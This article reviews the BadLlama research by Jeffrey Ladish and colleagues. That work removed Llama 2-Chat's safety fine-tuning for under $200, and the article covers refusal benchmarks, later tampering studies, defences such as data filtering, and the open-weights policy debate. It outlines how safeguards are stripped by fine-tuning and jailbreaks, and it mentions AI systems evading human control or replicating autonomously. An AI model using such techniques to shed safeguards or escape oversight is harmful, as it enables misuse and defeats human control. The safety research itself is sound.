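# Jeffrey Ladish on BadLlama and briefing policymakers about AI risk

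## Who is Jeffrey Ladish, and what was the interview about?

Jeffrey Ladish is a computer security specialist who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that investigates what current AI systems can do and explains it to policymakers and the public. In 2023, he and three colleagues altered Llama 2-Chat 13B, a conversational AI model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and put online for anyone to download. Their version, which they called BadLlama, rarely refuses such requests and cost less than $200 to make. The experiment was relevant to an existing dispute among AI companies, researchers and governments over whether developers should publish their models or keep them on their own computers and sell access.

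Michaël Trazzi interviewed Ladish about BadLlama, open release and briefing policymakers for The Inside View, his podcast on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes away its control over its own future). In *About*, Trazzi quotes a definition of an "inside view" as a prediction based on the details of a problem rather than the record of similar cases. He runs the show alone, for a specialist audience. In *Making 52 AI Alignment Video Explainers and Podcasts*, he counted 49 videos and podcasts in 2023 and said most episodes got 500 to 1,000 plays.

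No recording or transcript of the BadLlama interview has turned up, so its date and length are unknown. The fullest source for Ladish's views on the experiment is *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, his 2024 conversation with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

A different conversation between Ladish and Trazzi does survive, and the two are easy to confuse. It is a 33-minute episode of Trazzi's *The Inside View* titled *Jeffrey Ladish on AI Augmented Cyberwarfare and compute monitoring*. The episode is dated 27 January 2024 in the feed, three months after the BadLlama paper, but it is an edited recording of a live audio discussion on Twitter from January 2023, half a year before Llama 2 existed. The discussion covers automated hacking and monitoring the computing power that AI systems use.

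### From Anthropic to Palisade

Ladish helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes him as a former security engineer at the company who quit in 2022, but according to his biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), he did the work through Gordian, his own security consulting firm. He told Filan that he had also spent a year or two on biosecurity policy at Stanford, and his SCAI biography lists research on nuclear war. Palisade Research says he has helped advise the White House, the Department of Defense and congressional offices.

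According to the Inquirer, Ladish left Anthropic to do research that could help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control, and that led to Palisade. In November 2023, three weeks after the BadLlama paper appeared, he was a guest on a podcast about open-source AI. The episode page, Center for Humane Technology's *The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI* (2023), describes Palisade as studying the offensive capabilities of AI systems to understand the risk of losing control to them forever. Offensive capabilities are what a system can do for an attacker, chiefly hacking or deceiving people. They bear on loss of control because an AI system that can break into other people's computers would also be hard to confine or switch off.

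Palisade now says its mission is to help people and institutions build the understanding they need to avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". Its emphasis has shifted from studying attacks towards explaining them. Ladish told the interviewer Gus Docker that Palisade studies which strategic abilities are emerging in AI systems, then presents what it thinks it knows to the public and to policymakers. The Cognitive Revolution republished their conversation as *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*. The Inquirer reported that a couple of years after founding Palisade, Ladish concluded that there was now plenty of research on the subject but too few people who could explain it. BadLlama predates that shift, though he already had a public audience in mind for it.

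### Weights, training and safeguards

A large language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model weights, which are numbers learned in training. Llama 2-Chat 13B has about 13 billion weights, hence the "13B" in its name. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model.

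Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The training program feeds in a passage, takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a large body of text, about two trillion tokens for Llama 2. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with a list of more questions.

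Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. In its simplest form, it uses the same arithmetic as pre-training on different examples. Developers use instruction fine-tuning to make a base model answer questions and carry out tasks. They use safety fine-tuning to teach it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help writing malicious software or planning an attack. Both kinds adjust the weights that pre-training produced rather than adding a separate component, and a later round of fine-tuning can adjust those weights again.

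Ladish told Filan that a base model has already picked up many examples of nasty behaviour from the internet, and that safety fine-tuning mostly teaches it not to display that behaviour. "It's not unlearning," he said, but he added that he couldn't explain the mechanism well.

Less depends on safety fine-tuning when a developer controls the machines its model runs on, because the developer can add other safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control, and customers send in requests over the internet. The companies can screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the customer. They can also keep logs, close accounts and, if someone finds a way round the safeguards, change the model for everybody the same day.

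An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer does not see the requests or the answers. People who build products on the model may add their own filters, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave them out, and no one can recall the weights once copies are circulating. Meta's terms of use for Llama 2 forbid harmful applications, but this is a legal restraint, not a technical one. The safeguard included in the weights is the safety fine-tuning, and users can change those weights.

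The contrast is not absolute, because some developers sell fine-tuning of models they host. Ladish recalled experiments in which fine-tuning one of OpenAI's GPT models on a handful of examples noticeably weakened its refusals. A developer that hosts the model can still inspect the training examples and turn the customer away. Developers of open-weight models could also try to build in safety during pre-training, so that there is less harmful material in the model for anyone to recover. Ladish knew of such methods but regarded them as exceptions.

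### From the Llama 1 leak to BadLlama

Meta released Llama 1, the first of the series, in early 2023. It was only a base model, and Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Ladish told Filan that someone leaked the weights through a file-sharing link within a couple of weeks, which let anyone download what was then the most capable language model with publicly available weights. He thought the leak was predictable because thousands of researchers had access, and he suspected that Meta had expected it too.

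That summer Ladish was a mentor at MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior ones. Llama 1 was in general circulation, and he and two of his scholars, Pranav Gade and Simon Lermen, set out to learn whether someone with a model's weights could cheaply reverse its safety fine-tuning. Ladish believed most people would have guessed yes, but as far as he knew nobody had tested it. He was fairly confident they would succeed, but he didn't know whether it would be expensive.

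The team could not use Llama 1 for the test because it was a base model, with no safety fine-tuning to remove. They chose Alpaca, a version of Llama 1 that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions and to refuse some violent or otherwise harmful ones. The team planned to remove the refusals while keeping the ability to follow instructions, because a model that has lost that ability is of little use even if it no longer refuses anything.

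They had begun on this when, a few weeks later, Meta released Llama 2, including chat versions with safety fine-tuning. "I know what we're doing now," Ladish remembered thinking. Llama 2-Chat made for a much better experiment, because a sceptic could have dismissed a result on Alpaca by saying that a university project had never tried very hard to make its refusals difficult to remove. Llama 2-Chat came from one of the largest technology companies, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had by Ladish's account promised to put safety first this time. Ladish read Meta's description of its methods and thought the company had done "a pretty decent job". Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Ladish also write in a companion paper on the larger 70-billion-weight model, *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b*, that Meta had invested heavily in safety training before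 the release, with extensive red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers so that the developer can train against them.

Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta set out the procedure in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that accompanied the release. It has three steps.

1. **Supervised safety fine-tuning.** Annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and for each they wrote the safe answer that the model ought to give. Meta trained the model on these pairs. A few thousand such demonstrations were enough before the team moved on to the next method.

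2. **Safety training by reinforcement learning from human feedback.** Annotators wrote further adversarial prompts, compared two of the model's answers to each, and marked the safer one. From these choices Meta trained a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the usual form of this method, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores, so a lead of 2 points corresponds to a preference of about 88%. Meta then trained the chat model to produce answers with high scores. It had a separate reward model for helpfulness, and needed a rule for cases where the two pulled apart: the safety score counted if the prompt was one of the adversarial ones or if the safety score fell below 0.15, and otherwise the helpfulness score counted.

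3. **Safety context distillation.** Meta placed a short preface in front of an adversarial prompt, telling the model to act as a safe and responsible assistant, and collected the more careful answer that resulted. It then fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the preface. Since the preface sometimes made answers vague, Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

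The second step is much too elaborate for a small team to repeat quickly. But all three steps together produced an adjusted set of weights, which Meta then published. To undo the work, someone needed examples of the behaviour they wanted and enough computing power for one more round of fine-tuning, but not Meta's annotators or reward models.

The team first wrote up the project on 12 October 2023 in Gade, Ladish and Lermen's *unRLHF*, which acknowledges Palisade's support. *unRLHF* presents cheap removal of safety fine-tuning as "making a case against open-sourcing model weights" and also proposes a method for testing models more stringently. The paper itself, *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), followed on 31 October, with Rogers-Smith as a fourth author.

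Ladish gave a broader motive when Filan asked whether he had been thinking of near-term misuse or existential risk. He said the team mostly wanted to check a hypothesis that seemed likely to be true. He especially wanted to be able to make the point clearly in public, because he thought everyone should know such a basic property of these systems. He thought the immediate consequences concerned misuse, but he also took the result as a sign that fine-tuning would not be enough to align an artificial general intelligence, a future system with abilities across the whole range of human thought. If so little work could undo the training, he reasoned, the training had probably not gone very deep.

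## What did BadLlama show, and how strong is the evidence?

BadLlama showed that someone with the weights of a carefully safety-trained model could remove nearly all its refusals for under $200 while keeping nearly all its general ability. Other teams have since confirmed this on newer models at lower cost. The evidence is much weaker on whether the modified model's answers would have helped a criminal.

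### Refusals before and after

In both Llama 2 papers, the team fine-tuned Meta's chat model on examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, using a cheaper form of fine-tuning for the 70B model. They then measured the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Gade and colleagues compared BadLlama with the original Llama 2-Chat 13B and with WizardLM-uncensored, a version of Llama 2 13B that other developers had trained without guardrails and put online. This version was then the top "uncensored" Llama 2 13B model on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so it represented what anyone could already download.

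They began with AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful instructions, including one to write a script that exploits a software vulnerability. The refusal rates were as follows.

| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 99.03% | 98.84% | 98.65% |
| WizardLM-uncensored | 13.26% | 5.00% | 2.11% |
| BadLlama | 2.11% | 0.38% | 0% |

On one attempt, the original refused 515 times out of 520 and BadLlama refused 11 times. The later columns matter because a user who is refused can ask again.

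Gade and colleagues thought AdvBench was a poor test because it barely covered biological weapons and other large-scale harms, and 24 of its instructions were slight variations on how to build a bomb. They wrote their own test, RefusalBench, with 783 requests in seven categories: building weapons, cybercrime, harassment, hate speech, homicide, other illicit activities and misinformation. They wrote the first requests by hand, then had GPT-4 produce about ten similar ones from each. Three contractors judged whether each answer was a refusal, without knowing which model had produced it. The contractors disagreed on 3% of the answers, which Gade and colleagues settled themselves.

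Llama 2-Chat refused almost every request on RefusalBench. WizardLM-uncensored carried out 60% to 80% of the requests, depending on the category. BadLlama carried out about 99.5% in most categories and 90% in hate speech.

A model can also answer a milder request instead of refusing the original. To catch this, one evaluator scored every answer 0 (completely unhelpful), 0.5 (moderately helpful) or 1 (very helpful). Llama 2-Chat scored as completely unhelpful, WizardLM-uncensored as moderately helpful, and BadLlama between moderately and very helpful. A contractor also ranked the three models' answers to each request, and preferred BadLlama to WizardLM-uncensored in every category except hate speech.

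The team also ran the models on eight standard tests of general ability. BadLlama did slightly worse than Llama 2-Chat on most of them and slightly better on one.

*LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b* extended the result to the largest Llama 2 model, which was the most capable open-weight model at its release. The original refused 744 of the 783 RefusalBench requests (95%). The altered version refused 5 of them (0.6%) and 5 of the 520 AdvBench requests. Its general ability did not suffer. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations.

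The larger study also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak, which is wording added to a request to get round a model's refusals. The unaltered Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35% to 55% of AdvBench requests with the jailbreak, while the altered 7B and 70B models refused none. Prompting alone could therefore get past Meta's safeguards much of the time, but fine-tuning removed the remaining refusals.

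### The cost comparison

Meta reported using 368,640 GPU-hours to pre-train the 13B model, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the processors used for AI. Gade and colleagues priced this at $1.50 an hour:

368,640 × $1.50 = $552,960

BadLlama cost less than $200, or at most 133 GPU-hours at the same rate. At $552,960, pre-training the model cost more than 2,700 times as much as removing its refusals.

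Both figures cover only computing, not salaries at Meta or the BadLlama team's time. The ratio measures how much an attacker saves by starting from published weights. Someone who wanted an unrestricted model of this quality in 2023 did not have to spend half a million dollars on computing, because Meta had already spent it. The ratio does not compare the cost of removing refusals with the cost of adding them, because it excludes Meta's spending on safety fine-tuning.

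### How far the measurements go

The AdvBench figures are the least carefully measured, because Gade and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "I cannot". This method misses refusals in unusual words and wrongly counts answers that apologise and then comply. But the gap was about as large on RefusalBench, where people judged the answers. In the 70B study, the researchers checked their own model's RefusalBench answers with both a program and a human reader, and reported the higher number of refusals. Counting errors are too small to explain a fall from 744 refusals to 5.

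The helpfulness scores are a bigger problem. One person assigned them on a three-point scale, so we can't tell how far another rater would have agreed. The paper mentions no expert check of technical answers, and fluent instructions that would fail in practice could have scored 1.

A model that is willing to answer may not give a correct or useful answer. Volkov (2024) warned in *Badllama 3*, Palisade's follow-up on Meta's next generation of models, that a model with a high success rate on harmful requests "may output gibberish". Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *TamperBench* when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, purely to maximise its score for harmful answers. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. BadLlama's results on the general tests rule out such a collapse, but they cannot show that the model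 knew anything dangerous.

Ladish told Filan that BadLlama would answer any question but was "just not that smart", so it was not much help with many things. The team also did not measure marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it, for instance with a search engine.

### Withholding the method

Outsiders could not rerun the experiment because the team withheld the altered weights, the training data and the details of the method. The 70B paper distinguishes direct misuse of the altered model from misuse of a copy made by repeating the work. Keeping the weights private dealt with direct misuse, and keeping the data and exact method private was meant to prevent copying. The team offered to share RefusalBench on request.

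By then this secrecy could not protect much. Developers had already published versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon without guardrails, as Gade and colleagues reported. Two other teams had also posted similar experiments earlier in October 2023.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts but lets customers fine-tune. Training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. The team tested the models on 330 requests drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely, so a company could damage a model's refusals without meaning to. The team told OpenAI before publication and then released their code.

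The other paper was *Shadow Alignment* by Yang and colleagues. According to Gade and colleagues, 100 examples were enough to make Llama 2-Chat 13B give harmful answers to 99.5% of 200 test requests, and the 7B model to 98.5%.

These papers make up for much of what the BadLlama team withheld. Three groups using different data and scoring methods reached the same conclusion within a month, and one of them published its code. The other two papers also suggest that BadLlama overstated the difficulty. Ladish told Filan that his team had used thousands of examples, and that when the other results came out he thought, "Wow, it was even easier than we thought."

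Ladish said the lack of detail had been partly intentional, because the team didn't want to make it very easy for people to remove safeguards. By the time of that conversation, in 2024, he felt "pretty chill" about disclosure, since many others had removed safeguards too and published other methods. He was comfortable describing the approach in outline.

The cost kept falling. In July 2024 Volkov reported removing the safety fine-tuning from Llama 3 8B in one minute and from Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes, each on a single GPU. A standard method took 5 minutes and cost under $0.50 for the 8B model, and took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50 for the 70B model. Performance on general tests hardly changed. Volkov did not measure the quality of the harmful answers and said only that they looked reasonably good to the naked eye. Volkov also noted that someone had published a good unrestricted version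 of Llama 3 70B within 20 days of the model's release.

### Why is removal so easy?

Ladish argues that safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse without removing what it learned in pre-training, so a little more training is enough to bring that knowledge back out.

Filan asked whether someone who doesn't know how to build a nuclear weapon could fine-tune a model only on examples of rudeness and then get its help with the weapon. Ladish thought the model's willingness would carry over to new subjects. As a hypothetical example, he said the altered model could answer questions about anthrax even if the training data never mentioned it. He took this as a sign that the fine-tuning was disabling something rather than adding anything new. A result in the 70B paper fits this view. The team's training examples did not cover copyright, but with 103 copyright requests added to RefusalBench, the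 altered model still refused only 1.9% of all requests.

Filan then said that if refusal is such a thin layer, a handful of examples should be enough to add it as well as to remove it. Ladish answered that it might be "shallow over a pretty large surface area". Some jailbreaks work by putting a request into Swahili or ASCII art, because the model has not learned to refuse in those settings, and a developer has to cover all such settings. Ladish said he did not really understand why safety training generalised so poorly.

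His answer is reasonable but incomplete. A developer has to train the model to refuse harmful requests, however they are worded, while still answering harmless ones. Someone removing the safeguards doesn't need the model to tell the two apart, because a model that answers everything will do. That could explain the difference in effort, but it doesn't explain what changes inside the model.

Some research supports the idea that the knowledge remains. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that further fine-tuning can quickly revive what the wrapper hides. If that is right, a safeguard should last longer when the model never had the knowledge.

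### Can developers build safeguards that last?

Most defences train a finished model to resist later tampering. Their inventors often report that the defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

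Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five of the models had extra defences. The team scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were, and disregarded any attack that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. This partly addresses the weakness in BadLlama's measurements, although a convincing answer can still be wrong.

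Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, with a worst-case score above 0.74. The defence that lowered the worst-case score most, TAR, cut it by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. A smaller trial on Llama 3 70B produced a score of 0.93, so that model's size did not protect it. Some defences did better after tuning against a deliberately weakened attack. One cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but neither of the two defences the team tuned this way worked against the full-strength attack.

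Filtering the pre-training data has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. One filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A gentler version, for the last stage of training, used a small language model to select which of the flagged documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

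The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. This is good evidence for half of Ladish's explanation, since removing safeguards is much harder when the model has no underlying knowledge to recover.

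The result has limits. The team tested knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions on fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology, and the models were weaker than others of their size. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not much work, since the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think good training data might be the real obstacle for an attacker, because the biology dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to create. Casper and colleagues are less sure of this, and point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

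A filtered model can also use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the same kind of question. Adding a defence after training prevented this, but no combination they tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

Filtering can keep precise technical facts out of a model, because they come from a small part of the training data, but it seems to do little about a model's tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests. Gade and colleagues expected the worst uses of Llama 2 to be deception, harassment, persuasion and disinformation. None of those requires rare facts, so a filter like this one would not have stopped most of what BadLlama would do. Filtering out hacking knowledge would also hinder defenders, who need much the same knowledge as attackers.

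Results outside the laboratory are mixed too. Casper and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which one version of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. They suspect that success depends on the details of how the filtering is done, which developers seldom publish.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) rank filtering among the most durable defences available as of November 2026, but do not think it is enough alone. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, jointly wrote the framework. It also describes a newer idea of confining selected abilities to separate parts of a model during pre-training and leaving those parts out of the public release. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

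## Does the result count against releasing model weights?

BadLlama gives developers a good reason to test a model with its safeguards removed before they publish its weights. On its own, it doesn't show that they should keep the weights private. Whether they should depends on how much the altered model adds to what people could already do, and on what others would lose without open weights.

### From cheap removal to a test before release

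The argument in the two Llama 2 papers has three premises:

1. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety fine-tuning.
2. A developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them.
3. Later models will be able to do more harm than Llama 2.

If these are true, developers should find out what a model can do without its safeguards before they release it, while they can still act on the answer.

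BadLlama and the work that followed it established that removing a model's safety training costs little. No one seriously disputes that releasing weights is permanent, and an episode from June 2026 shows why that matters. As Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers. Meta could not have done the same with Llama 2 after releasing the weights, because anyone who had downloaded them could keep running the model.

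The third premise was a forecast in 2023. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b* named hacking, biological weapons and autonomous replication (a model copying itself to other machines and keeping itself running) as dangerous abilities that might arrive within a few years. The forecast was right about hacking. Llama 2 was nowhere near capable of breaking into a company's systems, but by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models had done this to other companies, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

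Gade and colleagues wanted the test to cover more than refusals. Someone with the weights can also train the model to be better at fraud or harassment. The team had not tried this but expected it to work well. By their standard, a developer should test the most harmful version of it an attacker could plausibly make.

Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the model's safety training at length but did not discuss the possibility that someone would remove it by fine-tuning, as the 70B paper points out. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested this risk by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It concluded that even these fell short of the "High" risk level in its own safety policy. A large developer can therefore do what the BadLlama team asked for, though it is unclear how many others do.

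*unRLHF* argued against open-sourcing weights, but the two papers that followed call only for risk assessment, which can end in a decision to release. To justify a ban, someone would have to show that the altered model enables serious harm that people could not otherwise do, and that this harm outweighs the benefits of release. They would also need some reason to think a ban would work when developers in other countries can keep publishing weights.

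Ladish favours much stricter rules. He told Filan that a government sharing his beliefs would make leading AI developers operate more like a nuclear weapons project than a technology company. He reasoned that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be ten years away or only two, and that even a 10% chance of two years justified drastic action. Someone who expected AGI much later could accept every result in the BadLlama papers and still reject that conclusion.

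### The marginal-risk objection

The main objection comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford. They accept that users can fine-tune safeguards away, but dispute how much this tells us about harm. They argue that researchers should measure marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. Those tools include closed models, whose safeguards also sometimes fail. If BadLlama gives someone instructions that are already on Wikipedia, it has complied with a harmful request but added no risk.

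Their framework has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then works out how large the risk already is, what defences exist, how much risk the open model adds, and how easily new defences could deal with that added risk. The last step is to state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said those six could not establish a marginal risk by themselves, but did not say the studies were wrong.

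The framework sometimes weighs against openness. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. But they found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent. Open image models let people without special skill make such images of a particular person, the software can run on a phone, and there were already victims.

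Ladish largely conceded the point. He praised a recent Stanford position paper, evidently this one, and said that people evaluating open-weight models should make the comparison it calls for. He said it makes no real difference if something takes two seconds with Llama and five with Google. He planned to measure the difference AI makes in hacking by giving security puzzles to people alone, people with AI tools, and AI systems alone. He also told Filan that AI mostly made deception cheaper and faster, and that imitating someone's voice was the one thing he couldn't have done without it.

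The two sides had similar views of the models available at the time. The 70B paper says the misuse risks of current models were limited, citing two studies, from RAND and OpenAI. Kapoor and colleagues cite the same studies for the finding that language models gave no significant help, beyond what the internet offers, in getting the information needed for a biological attack.

Ladish complained that the Stanford paper did not mention AGI: "if you leave out that part, you're leaving out the most important part." He argued that if developers keep publishing more powerful models, someone might eventually build AGI on top of them or learn how to build it by taking them apart. The paper does mention the idea that AI might take over, but only in a footnote that calls such scenarios speculative and sets them aside.

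The complaint is fair, because the framework covers known kinds of misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot account for dangers nobody yet understands. But a gap in the framework is not evidence for Ladish's scenario. Ladish himself recognized that anyone who tells this story has to explain why the leading companies, with better models, did not build AGI first. If those companies did build it first, open weights would have added little to the chance of AGI being built, though they would still affect who could run such a system without safeguards.

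A separate problem with comparing each model only with what is already available is that each release changes the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. If each release raised the risk by 5% over what came before, fifteen releases would more than double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). The report proposes setting a tolerable level of risk in advance and measuring against that. It also notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

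### Why hacking is the clearer case

Ladish is more confident about AI-assisted hacking than about AI-assisted biological attacks, although he has worked on both. Very few people want to commit mass murder with a pathogen, and he thinks the main thing preventing such attacks is that few of those people could carry one out. A model might make ten times as many people capable, and he said that could be a big deal. But there have been so few attempts that it is hard to tell whether attacks are rare because they are difficult or because hardly anyone tries. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle, in which case a model that supplies it would change less than one might fear.

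The motive for hacking is already well known. Ransomware gangs break into computers, encrypt the files and charge the owners to get them back. "It's a big industry," Ladish told Filan, and he had no doubt that the gangs would use AI wherever it was useful. Hacking also depends almost entirely on knowledge. An attacker has to know where a flaw is and how to write code that exploits it, but doesn't need a laboratory or rare materials. An AI system can try an attack, see at once whether it worked and easily try again, so Ladish expected AI to progress faster in hacking than in biology.

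If this argument is right, criminals will use AI to hack, but it doesn't show how much damage they will do. Ladish did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, but they then have to install the fix on every affected machine without breaking anything else. He expected Google and Apple to manage this well and the makers of cheap internet-connected devices to fall behind.

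Kapoor and colleagues reached their low rating by assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically. They made that assessment in February 2024, before the break-ins of 2026, so someone would need to redo it for current models, as their framework requires when models improve.

### The benefits of open weights

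Releasing model weights saves money for everyone who builds on them, including attackers. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training the Llama 2 series at about $6 million, and anyone who downloads the weights can build on that work without paying for it. The 70B paper acknowledges that cheap fine-tuning lets many more people develop "malicious or useful systems".

Safety research is one of the clearest benefits of releasing weights. Researchers need the weights to examine how a model represents information, or to change part of it and see what happens. BadLlama depended on published weights, as did most of the later work on making safeguards harder to remove. Closed models' safeguards make them unsuitable for some studies, such as simulations of how people behave online, including how they abuse each other. When a company retires a closed model, outside researchers can no longer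 repeat experiments on it. But tracing a model's bias to its source also requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models often withhold.

Open weights also make people less dependent on a few companies. The owner of a hosted model decides what it will and won't do, and can withdraw it. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of a dispute that didn't involve most of them. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machines would have kept access to it. Hospitals and banks can also use such a model without sending confidential records to its developer.

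The effect on competition is less certain. Small companies can use open weights to build products that compete with those of larger companies, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this does much to reduce the dominance of a few companies in chips and computing. The *International AI Safety Report* treats the overall effect on competition as an important gap in the evidence. In a 2023 podcast episode with Ladish and the researcher Elizabeth Seger, the Center for Humane Technology asked whether open-sourcing was the only way to "dilute the power of big tech", but the evidence doesn't show that it is.

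Most of these benefits do not require a developer to publish every model. If a test shows that a model is too dangerous to release, the developer can withhold it while researchers and companies keep using earlier ones. The developer could also give the weights only to approved researchers, though they might still leak, as Llama 1's did.

### Stolen weights

A company that keeps its weights private can still have them stolen. Ladish pointed out that a thief could strip the safeguards from them, just as his team had done with published weights. He thought someone who had stolen a system to catch up with a rival would be tempted to remove even the safeguards that the original developer had added for its own protection, because safeguards can make a system less useful.

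Weights are unusually attractive to steal because a thief with enough computers to run the model can use them straight away. Ladish contrasted them with the plans for the F-35 fighter, which China stole but could not turn into an aircraft without factories and extensive practical experience.

RAND, an American research institute, grades security against such thefts from level 1 to level 5. A company at level 3 can keep out most criminals, one at level 4 can stop most attacks by governments, and one at level 5 can withstand the most capable governments even when they make the theft a priority. In 2024 Ladish thought the leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. He mentioned Lapsus$, a criminal group that had broken into Nvidia and Microsoft and was much less capable than most state hackers. He acknowledged that such estimates are weak, since a company robbed by a skilled attacker may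 never find out.

The size of the weights helps the defender. If a model takes up a terabyte and the data centre's outgoing connection is capped at 100 kilobytes a second, copying it out takes about 116 days. Ladish liked this kind of limit but didn't think it was enough alone. It does little to protect the source code used for training, which is far smaller. He thought losing the code might be more dangerous than losing the weights, because a thief could use it to train a stronger model and ignore the original developer's precautions.

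Ladish doubted that companies would do enough to protect their weights unprompted. Strict security slows down a company's research, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of society. He thought OpenAI could lose its weights and still be very successful.

Poor security weakens the case for keeping weights private but doesn't remove it. A theft may give a model to only one government or gang, while publication gives it to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it.

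### Law and policy

In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration took on the task, and in July 2024 NTIA (2024) advised the government not to restrict the weights of current models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring the risks and preparing to act, and it recommends monitoring. It leaves open the possibility of restricting some classes of model later.

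This fits the evidence of 2024, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that released weights can't be recalled. NTIA acknowledges that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only once models with dangerous abilities exist. If the first such model is closed, the government still has time to act before an open one matches it, but if the first is open, monitoring will detect the problem too late.

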